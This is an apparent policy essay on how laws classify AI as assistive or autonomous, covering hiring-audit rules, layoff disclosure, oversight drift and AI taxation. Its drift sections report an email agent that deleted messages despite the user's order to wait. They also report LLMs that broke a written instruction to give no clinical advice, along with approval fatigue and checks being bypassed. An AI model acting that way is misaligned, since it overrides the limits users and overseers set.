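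The law applies to an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to an interview and 30% to experience. It no longer applies if the employer changes its policy to weight the three equally, provided that the score never overrules the other factors. This is a notch, because a shift of less than seven percentage points removes every duty. The employer also writes its own policy, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that if a hiring manager in practice pays most attention to the score, it isn't clear how anyone would find out.

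### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the best-known test of the law, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law at the time, and Consumer Reports lists 14 audits and 12 notices for that group.

Students found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but those employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may give the tool too little weight to be covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted an audit that a student missed, since each search lasted at most 30 minutes and some audits were buried in footers or drop-down menus. The study's term for this is "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether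 the law required the employer to post anything.

Gerchick and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a longer search. They spent hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by early November 2024, covering roughly 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is suspicious, but such software doesn't always score candidates, and the law doesn't cover scores that carry too little weight.

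Employers with bad audit results may be keeping them private, since publishing them could invite a discrimination lawsuit. Most published results looked acceptable under the federal rule of thumb, but Consumer Reports mentions forthcoming research suggesting that many hiring tools would fail it. The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to almost $550,000 over a year, but a rational employer multiplies that by the chance of getting caught, which was very low.

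In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and DLA Piper reports that 75% never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

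All 32 companies had published an audit, so even a perfect review of them could not have caught an employer that published nothing, which is the easiest way to avoid the law. Complaints are unlikely to expose such employers, because the city asks people who complain to name the tool, and an applicant who received no notice will rarely know its name.

The city replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is unconvincing because the city had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints.

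The city's approach has since become more aggressive. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More investigators should raise the chance of detecting violations, especially if they look beyond complaints. But the definition will be no easier to apply, because they will still have to prove how much weight an employer gave to a score.

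### A box that nobody ticked

New York State asks about job effects much more directly. Employers there must give notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must then specify whether AI or another technology was responsible, as TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI* explains.

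After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 3 December 2026) also reported that no company had ticked it in the year after the change. The article cites national figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which show that AI was a stated reason for 142,393 job cuts in 2026, or 21% of the total.

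The innocent explanation is that automation contributed to very few of the New York layoffs. By a rough calculation, if it contributed to 1% of them and every company answered honestly, there would be a 20% chance that none of 160 companies ticked the box. If it contributed to 5%, the chance would be less than one in 3,000. The national figure of 21% does not show that 5% is too low for companies, because it is a share of jobs and a handful of huge employers could account for much of it. Still, zero is surprising if every company answered fully.

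Another explanation is embarrassment. A company that tells investors how much work its AI does may not want an official record that the AI replaced its staff. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* mentions this risk to reputation and notes that companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which makes it hard to trace layoffs to that technology. A manager who cuts a department after a bad year, knowing that software can cover part of the work, could deny in good faith that automation was the cause.

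The question is also vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Many job losses are never reported on the form. Replacing four clerks at an insurer would fall far below the size of a mass layoff, as would a decision to stop hiring juniors.

These explanations are probably all partly true, and the count is not enough to distinguish between them. It does show that a disclosure rule can fail even when honesty would not increase a firm's taxes or legal duties.

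Other legislatures are nevertheless adopting similar rules. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It takes effect in July 2027 and leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature went further, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on AI's effects on hiring and business practices (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Annual reports would at least reveal job losses that happen through slower hiring.

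### Humanwashing and what deters it

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims known as greenwashing. They define humanwashing as language that presents a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks, and they argue that the law encourages it. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to mention a human without being more specific.

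Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a good reason not to trust the phrase as a promise of quality. The human may still add something, because a combination can do better than the AI alone but worse than the person alone.

They advise suspecting humanwashing wherever the human has "no evident effect". This is sensible advice for someone reading advertisements, but it would be as poor a legal test as a minimum override rate, because even careful reviewers rarely change an accurate model's output.

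Heavier penalties are the simplest deterrent. In the example of the 10% credit, officials who detect only one sham in ten would have to take $1.5 million, seven and a half times the credit, from each cheat they catch to make shams unprofitable. A legislature could set such a penalty, but it would be very harsh on firms that had misunderstood the rules, and the British experience with research relief suggests that honest mistakes are common. If officials detected half of all shams, they would need to take only $300,000 from each cheat they caught.

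Disclosure works better when employers cannot stay silent. New York City could require each large employer to state every year whether it uses no hiring tool, one the law does not cover, or one the law covers. An employer that says its tool is not covered would have to give the weights it relies on. A determined liar could still evade the law, but an employer that now says nothing would have to put a false statement on record to do so. The city could also use the statements to choose which of the 253 employers without an audit in the student study to visit first.

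Someone must then check the statements against what happens at work. For a claims system, logs of approvals and opened documents would expose a clerk who never read the files. But firms can fake logs too, for instance by making the software wait two minutes before it accepts a click, so an auditor should also ask clerks to explain a few recent decisions. New York City has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations, which should make it much harder for firms to pass off a nominal reviewer as a real one.

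## How the line moves when the model changes

A system can also cross a classification line when nobody is trying to cheat. This boundary drift has three causes. The product can change (product drift), people can change how they use it (use drift), or its output can exceed what a competent person can check (reference drift).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, underwent product drift in August 2026. By default, it used to ask users for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Since 14 August, new sessions on several plans have instead sent each action through an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For users who kept the default settings, an assistive system became a largely autonomous one overnight, and this required no change to the underlying model.

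Use drift can happen within an afternoon. Before the switch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so the comparison probably exaggerates the decline. Still, it fits the "approval fatigue" that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes among people who oversee agents.

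Reference drift is harder to notice because the product and the reviewer can both stay the same while the workload grows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A rule that staff must review all of an AI's output may be easy to follow when a legislature writes it and impossible to follow two years later.

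The work can also become harder to check. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would argue for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

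Some participants may have been persuaded by good arguments. But an auditor could not test such reviewers by planting errors, because neither option was wrong. Interviews would not help much either. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor who asks clerks to explain their recent decisions could therefore hear a fluent explanation that came from the software.

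### A model with no single purpose

Intended purpose works best as a legal test for a product that does one thing. A general-purpose model can draft a wedding speech, correct a program and suggest what is causing a patient's chest pain, all without an update. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that such models carry disclaimers against use for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health. If the law considers only the maker's declared purpose, the disclaimer determines how the model is classified, regardless of how people use it.

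*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a model would stay within a declared purpose when instructed to. According to the study's 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, the researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were supporting a doctor's office and were not authorised as medical devices. The researchers therefore instructed them not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

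Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties. The first asked for advice on preventive care, the second described an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and the third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran the sequence five times, producing 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rules | Llama 3 responses that broke the rules |
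|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Desperate intern | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

Llama 3 also began to give forbidden advice in four of the preventive-care responses, but then replaced it with a refusal.

The results cover five emergencies and two models from May 2024, so the percentages poorly predict what current models would do. The general finding, that a written instruction did not reliably keep a model inside its legal class, is more likely to hold. The instruction reflected the FDA's 2022 guidance, but specific advice in an emergency would still fail the criteria in the 2026 version.

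It is less clear that the models should have obeyed. Much of the advice was to do what a bystander should do, such as call an ambulance or give naloxone for an overdose, and withholding it to preserve a model's legal status could result in a death. The preprint describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, but its table lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for both anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

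The study also doesn't prove that either model was legally a device, because that depends on what the maker intends. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* says such tools would likely be devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to one disease. They concede that nobody knows the best way to test a system with such a broad purpose.

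EU law has a similar difficulty. It requires makers of medical software to identify and estimate the risks of their products. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general abilities conflict with this approach, even after the maker has adapted the model to one medical task.

Some critics would infer a product's purpose from what it does. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health is a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of argument about chatbots that act as therapists. Inferring purpose this way would stop makers from escaping regulation with a disclaimer, but a regulator would have to decide how much medical or therapeutic conversation makes a general chatbot a medical device.

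Disclaimers also change over time. EMARKETER reports on a study in which 26% of AI responses to medical queries carried a warning in 2022 and 1% did in 2025. An official who relied on those warnings as evidence of the makers' purpose would have lost most of that evidence, even if no maker had formally changed what its model was for.

### How settings turn an assistant into an agent

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. In practice, much of that decision is a choice of settings.

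Suppose the insurer's drafting system handles 200 claims a day. Of these, 60 are for $100 or less and 150 are for $500 or less. The model is the same in every row of the table.

| What the insurer allows the system to do | Claims paid with no clerk acting |
|---|---|
| Read files and write drafts | 0 |
| Send payments, after a clerk confirms each one | 0 |
| Send payments of up to $100 without confirmation | 60 |
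| Send payments of up to $500 without confirmation | 150 |
| Send any payment without confirmation | 200 |

In the second row, the system gets a new tool but the clerk stays in control. Removing the confirmation step makes the system autonomous, and the spending limit determines how many claims it handles on its own. Osmond and Jego object to laws that treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They argue that an agent runs in a loop of acting and observing the results, and a program either has such a loop or doesn't. They are right about the software, but the claimants' experience changes by degrees, so it would make more sense to classify each kind of decision than the whole system.

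Usage data support the view that the product around a model affects how autonomously the model works. Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. Among sessions that used a Sonnet model, autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, the company's tool for longer office tasks. Across all models, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chatbot and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

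An inspector could examine some of these settings before anyone uses the system. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent by its possible impact and the oversight it allows, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. But the score would be out of date as soon as a customer raised a spending limit.

### The confirmation step as a legal boundary

A confirmation step is an attractive place to draw a legal line because it exists before any harm occurs, the software can log it, and nothing happens until a person acts.

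The software has to enforce the step, though. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the agent had followed the same routine for weeks on a test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, it began deleting emails, apparently because it had lost the instruction while condensing the messages. Yue could not stop it using a phone and had to run to the computer. If the email service had refused deletions until Yue pressed a button, the lost instruction would not have mattered.

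Batch approval is a harder test. After a power cut, a clerk might check the outage record, look down the list of amounts, and approve 40 claims for spoiled food at once. That seems reasonable when the claims are nearly identical. Approving 40 unrelated claims this way would be a formality, but the log would contain one approval and 40 payments in both cases. A statute could allow batches only where the same fact decides every case, although an official would then need to read some of the files to check this.

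Standing permissions, such as a "don't ask again" button, blur the line further. The user approves a category of actions in advance, so no person acts on each case. Some of these permissions are trivial, such as letting an agent list the files in a folder, while others are almost unlimited. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. It counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules covered tools such as Python, which can do nearly anything. An official who read only the manual would not have known that many users had largely switched off the confirmation step it described.

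The boundary can also favour the less safe arrangement. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A statute that relied on human confirmation would class the testers' arrangement as assistive and auto mode as autonomous. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect, so the gap may be smaller in real work, though it is unlikely to vanish.

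People seem to pay more attention when the system asks them to approve something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This is weak evidence of careful review, because plans may deserve rejection more often. Still, it suggests that a law should require confirmation for a few consequential actions, such as large payments or permanent deletions, instead of hundreds of clicks a day.

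### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's Economic Index is a rare public record of how people's use of one AI system has changed. It classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or keeps sending the result back for changes. Other types of conversation count as augmentation.

The starting shares come from an outside summary of the first *Anthropic Economic Index report*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November 2025 shares and the change since the previous edition, and the August figures can be calculated from these. The February 2026 figure comes from PPC Land.

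| Chatbot conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| First edition, early 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| August 2025 | About 47% | About 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not given |

The shares add up to 100% in the first row but not in the next two, so the editions probably handled unclassified conversations differently. The latest edition, published in June 2026, focuses on what each session produced and how much autonomy Claude had, and doesn't continue the series in its main text.

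Automation in the chatbot rose and then fell back even as models improved, partly because work moved elsewhere. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that coding was migrating from the chatbot to more automated workflows in the API. As the most heavily delegated work leaves the chatbot, augmentation can make up a larger share of what remains.

PPC Land attributes the sharp drop in API automation in February 2026 to a shift in how workflows are classified, rather than to a move away from delegation. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so a single call may reveal little about who was directing the job.

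Data on approvals are closer to the legal question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and the August article reports 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell by more than half in five months. Neither figure includes actions for which users had already turned off permission requests. The August article also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

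In the chatbot, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to hand over whole tasks. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code grant it more autonomy than new users, who approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

A regulator should not set a threshold from these numbers. They describe one company's customers, many of whom write software, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely delegate. The June edition also replaced week-long samples with continuous ones. The categories are a more basic limitation, because a translator's use of Claude may still count as automation even if the translator checks every sentence of the draft. An insurance regulator would need to know whether a clerk opened the file, which no classifier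 can detect from the conversation alone.

### Legal tools for a moving line

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a medical device agree on future updates with the FDA in advance. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device's intended use stays the same. For example, the maker of a retinal test might plan to retrain its software for a new camera.

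This suits a product with one task and a measurable error rate. Writing a plan for a general-purpose model would be much harder, because its next version may gain abilities that nobody listed. The plans also apply only to devices, so if an update turns unregulated decision support into software that should be regulated as a device, the maker has no plan to breach.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the maker did not plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Removing a confirmation step would probably qualify if it weakened the human oversight that the Act requires.

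The Act separates providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. Osmond and Jego object that this separation breaks down when a customer runs someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act partly addresses this. A bank that buys a general-purpose assistant for writing letters takes on the provider's duties if it then uses the assistant to score loan applicants, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. But if the bank connects the assistant to its customer database for a purpose that is not on the high-risk list, the assistant may become far more autonomous without the bank taking on those duties.

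A review date requires lawmakers or regulators to re-examine the law rather than the product, as some rules for the most advanced "frontier" models already do. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that no model on the market had crossed when the US government first used it in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California requires an annual reassessment of the definition, and the European Commission has the power to amend the EU's threshold. For assistive systems, reviewers could repeat an experiment every two years to measure how many planted errors a trained clerk catches in the time employers allow.

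Regulators could also reclassify a system when evidence shows that its use no longer fits its class. The Paragon Health Institute proposes periodic revalidation or performance monitoring for medical AI whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could seriously harm patients. A similar rule for claims software could require insurers to report how many payments are made without a clerk's involvement and how many planted errors the clerks catch. If one insurer's clerks stopped reading the claims, the regulator could reclassify that insurer's use of the software without changing the classification for more careful competitors.

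| Legal tool | Product drift | Use drift | Reference drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plan | Catches updates outside the plan, but only for devices | Misses it, unless the plan requires monitoring of users | Mostly misses it |
| Substantial modification | Catches unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | Misses it, because the system has not changed | Misses it, unless an update causes it |
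| Review date | Catches it late | Catches it if reviewers collect data from workplaces | Catches it if reviewers test what people can still check |
| Reclassification on evidence of use | Catches changes that show up in the logs | Catches it if the evidence includes planted errors | Catches some of it, where there are errors to find |

Reference drift also leaves a regulator with the hardest decision. If a review finds that competent clerks no longer have time to check the drafts, the regulator can require insurers to give each clerk fewer claims, which removes much of the saving insurers bought the software for. Otherwise it has to treat the system as autonomous, even though a clerk still approves every payment.

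## Rules that depend less on the line

Regulators would not have to decide whether an insurer's AI system is still assistive if the insurer's taxes and duties were the same for assistive and autonomous systems. Several kinds of rule work this way, but each raises a different classification question.

| Rule | Aim it could serve | What officials must decide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for added staff | Protecting jobs | Who counts as an added worker |
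| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Removing a tax reason to automate | How heavily each is taxed now |
| Tax on AI services or computing | Replacing lost taxes on wages | What counts as an AI service, and who is using it |
| Same duties for every important decision | Protecting the person affected | Which decisions are important |

### Paying for jobs

South Korea gives firms a tax credit for each worker they add, whatever machines they buy. According to KPMG, until the end of 2025 a small firm in the Seoul area could claim 14.5 million won (about $11,000) a year for each added worker from a favoured group, such as young or disabled people, and 8.5 million for any other added worker. Medium-sized firms got 8 million and 4.5 million, respectively. Large firms got 4 million, and only for workers from the favoured groups. The credit lasted three years, or two for large firms.

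If headcount fell in the following two years, the firm had to repay the credit for the lost jobs and received nothing more. In December 2025 the National Assembly abolished this recovery rule for tax years starting in 2026. The credit now starts lower and rises if the jobs last. For a favoured worker at a small firm in the Seoul area, it is 7 million won in the first year, 16 million in the second and 17 million in the third.

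Suppose a small claims-handling company near Seoul adds four young workers. The table gives its total credit over three years.

| Headcount from the second year | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| All four jobs remain | 174 million won | 160 million won |
| One job goes | 43.5 million won | 127 million won |
| All four jobs go | Nothing | 28 million won |

Under the old rule, losing one job in four cost the company three quarters of its credit. The new rule is fairer to a company that has a bad year, but it is a weaker deterrent, because a company that replaces all four people with software after a year can keep 28 million won.

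Under either rule, the tax office needs the company's payroll but doesn't have to judge its software. If AI helps the company win business and hire, the company gets the credit, even if the same product eliminates jobs elsewhere. Using payroll has a big advantage over predicting a product's effect on employment when the company buys it.

The main weakness is that the government also pays for hiring that would have happened anyway. If four in five of the favoured workers would have got their jobs without the credit, each extra job costs 200 million won (about $154,000) over three years, not 40 million. The new law reduces this waste by giving no credit for the first five workers a medium-sized firm adds or the first ten a large firm adds. But ten workers are a much bigger expansion for an employer of 500 than for one of 20,000.

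In August 2026 the government proposed ending the credit for large firms from 2027 (Edaily, 2026). A business federation objected that this could reduce the supply of good jobs for young people (iNews24, 2026). A decision was due in December (Forvis Mazars, 2026). A large firm gets only 8 million won over two years for a young worker, which seems too little to determine whether the firm creates a permanent job. Ending the credit for large firms would therefore probably lead to few job losses.

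The choice of base year also affects how many new jobs are counted. The Korean credit compares headcount with the previous year, so a company that dismisses 20 of its 100 staff and hires 20 people a year later appears to have added 20 jobs. If the base were its average headcount over the previous three years (100, 100 and 80), the increase would be about seven. Under either base, a company that keeps all its clerks while its competitors dismiss theirs gets no credit, although that may be the best outcome available in a shrinking trade.

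Outsourcing can distort the count in either direction. A firm that moves contractors onto its own payroll adds employees without creating work. A firm that replaces an outside call centre with AI loses no employees, because the people who lost their jobs worked for another company.

Officials also have to decide which jobs count. Under the new law, a part-time worker counts if they average at least 60 hours a month over the year. Asia Business Daily's *'Integrated Employment Tax Credit' Applies Even if Temporary and Short-Hour Workers Increase* (2024) describes a finance ministry proposal that year for an additional credit for temporary and very short-hour work, based on the increase in a firm's labour costs. Critics feared that it would encourage insecure jobs. The ministry replied that firms could already get high credits for adding low-paid, non-regular workers. A credit based on labour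 costs would at least reflect hours and pay, which a headcount mostly misses.

### Taxing labour and machines alike

A government could also stop taxing machines more lightly than labour. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimate that US labour has faced an effective tax rate of about 25% for four decades. For equipment, software and buildings, the rate fell from about 15% in the 1990s to about 5%. These figures come from a summary by a critic, Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, published by the Tax Foundation, a US think tank.

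Suppose a firm can have a task done by a worker who wants $75 after tax or by a machine that costs $90 before tax, including a normal return for its owner. For simplicity, each tax below is a share of the firm's total payment.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $75.00 | $90.00 |
| Cost with 25% tax on labour and 5% on machines | $100.00 | $94.74 |
| Cost with 15% tax on both | $88.24 | $105.88 |

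When labor is taxed more heavily than machines, a firm can end up buying a machine even though a worker could do the task at a lower cost before tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo call such automation excessive. Equal taxes would prevent it without anyone having to classify the machine as assistive or autonomous. They would also make both a tool that helps a designer and a robot that replaces a welder more expensive.

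Watson disputes both the harm and the gap. He cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that robots raised growth, wages and productivity without affecting total hours worked, but also found some evidence of harm to low-skilled workers. The study is useful evidence against assuming that automation destroys jobs, but its data end long before firms could buy software that drafts claims decisions.

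Watson also cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that taxes on labour were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. Both sets of estimates could be right, because Saez and Zucman's rates are averages for all capital, whereas a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine cares about the tax on that machine. Watson draws the same distinction.

His best argument is that firms already deduct wages from taxable profit immediately, so letting them deduct the cost of a machine immediately treats labour and machines alike. That is correct for the firm's own profit tax, but much of the estimated burden on labour comes from payroll tax and the worker's income tax, neither of which applies to a machine. The machine's owner does pay tax on profits above the normal return, so the comparison is less lopsided than "25% against 5%" sounds.

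The US tax law of July 2025 did much of what Watson had recommended. It permanently restored the full first-year deduction for equipment and most software bought after 19 January 2025, and it let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development.

Under the previous rules for 2025, a company that bought a $100,000 server could typically deduct $52,000 in the first year, which saved $10,920 at the 21% corporate rate. It can now deduct the full price in the first year and save $21,000. Total deductions over the server's life are the same, so the benefit comes from getting them sooner. Payroll tax on a $100,000 salary is still $15,300, half of it paid by the employer. The law gave some workers temporary deductions for tips and overtime, but for most workers the gap between how labour and equipment are taxed is wider than it was in 2024.

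### Taxes on AI services, tokens and computing

Another reason to tax AI is to replace lost tax revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's Brookings Institution article *The future of tax policy* (2026). Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts the share at around 84%, apparently because it counts all individual income tax, including tax on investments and business income.

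Korinek and Lockwood compare five proposals. They favour taxes on what people consume and oppose taxes on the capital firms use to produce it. The last column below adds the boundary each proposal would create.

| Proposal | What the government would tax | Korinek and Lockwood's view | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | AI assistants and other online services that consumers buy | Sound | Digital services and other services |
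| Token tax | Text or images that AI generates for final users | Sound if businesses are exempt | Private and business use |
| Robot services tax | Automated services for consumers, such as robotic delivery | Sound | Automated and human service |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robotic equipment | Discourages useful investment | Robots and other machines |
| Compute tax | Computing resources or AI hardware | Discourages useful investment | AI computing and other computing |

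Korinek and Lockwood want to exempt business use from a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, because a tax on every sale builds up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services to a software firm, which adds $100 of work and sells to an insurer, which adds another $100 and sells to a household. A 10% tax on the final sale raises $30. If each firm passes on its costs, a 10% tax on each of the three sales raises $64.10, while a company that did all the work itself would still pay $30. The tax would therefore favour big companies that build their own AI.

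Because the exemption covers business users, an insurer that replaces four clerks with AI would pay no token tax, while a customer who asks a chatbot to explain the insurer's refusal letter would. The tax could help pay for retraining the clerks, but it gives the insurer no reason to keep them.

Deciding who is a business can also be hard. A freelance translator may use the same subscription to translate clients' documents and plan a holiday. Value-added tax already deals with this by charging everyone and letting registered businesses reclaim the tax on business purchases. Using that system seems better than inventing a separate one for AI.

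Tokens are also a poor measure of value. A tax of $0.50 per million tokens would double the price of a model that costs $0.50 per million, but add only 2% to the price of one that costs $25. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and someone who runs a free model on their own computer buys nothing that could be taxed. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid the first two problems but miss free chatbots.

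The robot services tax was supposed to avoid the need to distinguish assistive from autonomous systems, but officials would still have to do so. For example, if software plans the route, a van drives itself and a person carries the parcel to the door, an official would have to decide whether the delivery was automated.

Some robot-tax proposals depend on the same distinction even more directly. Transformer describes a plan by the tax lawyer Xavier Oberson to tax an imputed salary, roughly what a firm would have paid the workers its technology replaced. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, suggests reducing a firm's deduction for interest on loans that pay for AI or robots if it uses them to replace jobs. Under both proposals, someone must establish that the technology replaced workers. Spencer Bastani, an economist, told Transformer that it is hard in practice to tell whether a "robot"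 replaces labour or simply enhances capital.

Bogenschneider thinks autonomous agents could make taxable automation easier to define. Participants in a February 2026 KPMG roundtable doubted this, because a modern AI system combines many layers of software, data and human oversight, and it is hard to say which part is the robot. They also mentioned taxes linked to profits per employee, which need no definition of AI but would fall on an investment firm with 20 highly paid staff and no robots.

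Most participants preferred to adapt existing taxes. That is sensible for now, as long as the aim is revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood would change their advice if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested most of what they earned. Such companies might pay little in wages, dividends or profit tax, so the government might have to tax the resources they accumulated. A tax office would then have to decide whether AI or people controlled a company, so taxation would again depend on autonomy.

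Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which has proposed a similar sequence of taxes. AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer a tax on consumers to one on data centres. But the argument about taxes building up along a supply chain doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The same duties whoever signs

A law that protects patients, borrowers or claimants could apply the same duties to every decision above a certain level of importance. US lending law has partly worked this way for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, or tell them they can ask for reasons. This duty applies whether a computer refused the loan, a loan officer copied the computer's answer, or the officer assessed the application personally.

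If a bank had the same duties whether a person or an AI system made a decision, it would have no incentive to hire a nominal reviewer. This would also protect people from careless human decisions, which rules on automated decisions usually ignore. Applicants would know their rights without having to find out how the bank reached its decision.

The disadvantage is the cost for simple tools. Suppose a law requires an explanation of each refusal, which costs $2, and an annual accuracy test, which costs $30,000.

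| | Large insurer with an AI system | Small insurer with a spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 5,000 | 100 |
| Cost of explanations | $10,000 | $200 |
| Cost of the test | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost per claim | $0.80 | $30.20 |

Cheap duties, such as giving reasons and correcting wrong data, could apply to everyone. Expensive ones could depend on how many people a system affects and how badly a mistake could hurt them. If the expensive duties applied to everyone, a small insurer might reasonably go back to pen and paper, which would not improve its decisions. European medical device law shows the danger of applying such duties too widely, since it requires outside assessment even of drug-interaction alerts.

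Legislators would still have to define which decisions are important. Refusing a claim of A$500 for spoiled food matters little to most households but a great deal to a few. Any fixed dollar threshold is arbitrary, but an insurer can't easily change the size of a claim, whereas it can easily add a clerk's signature to an automated decision.

### Advance rulings and safe harbours

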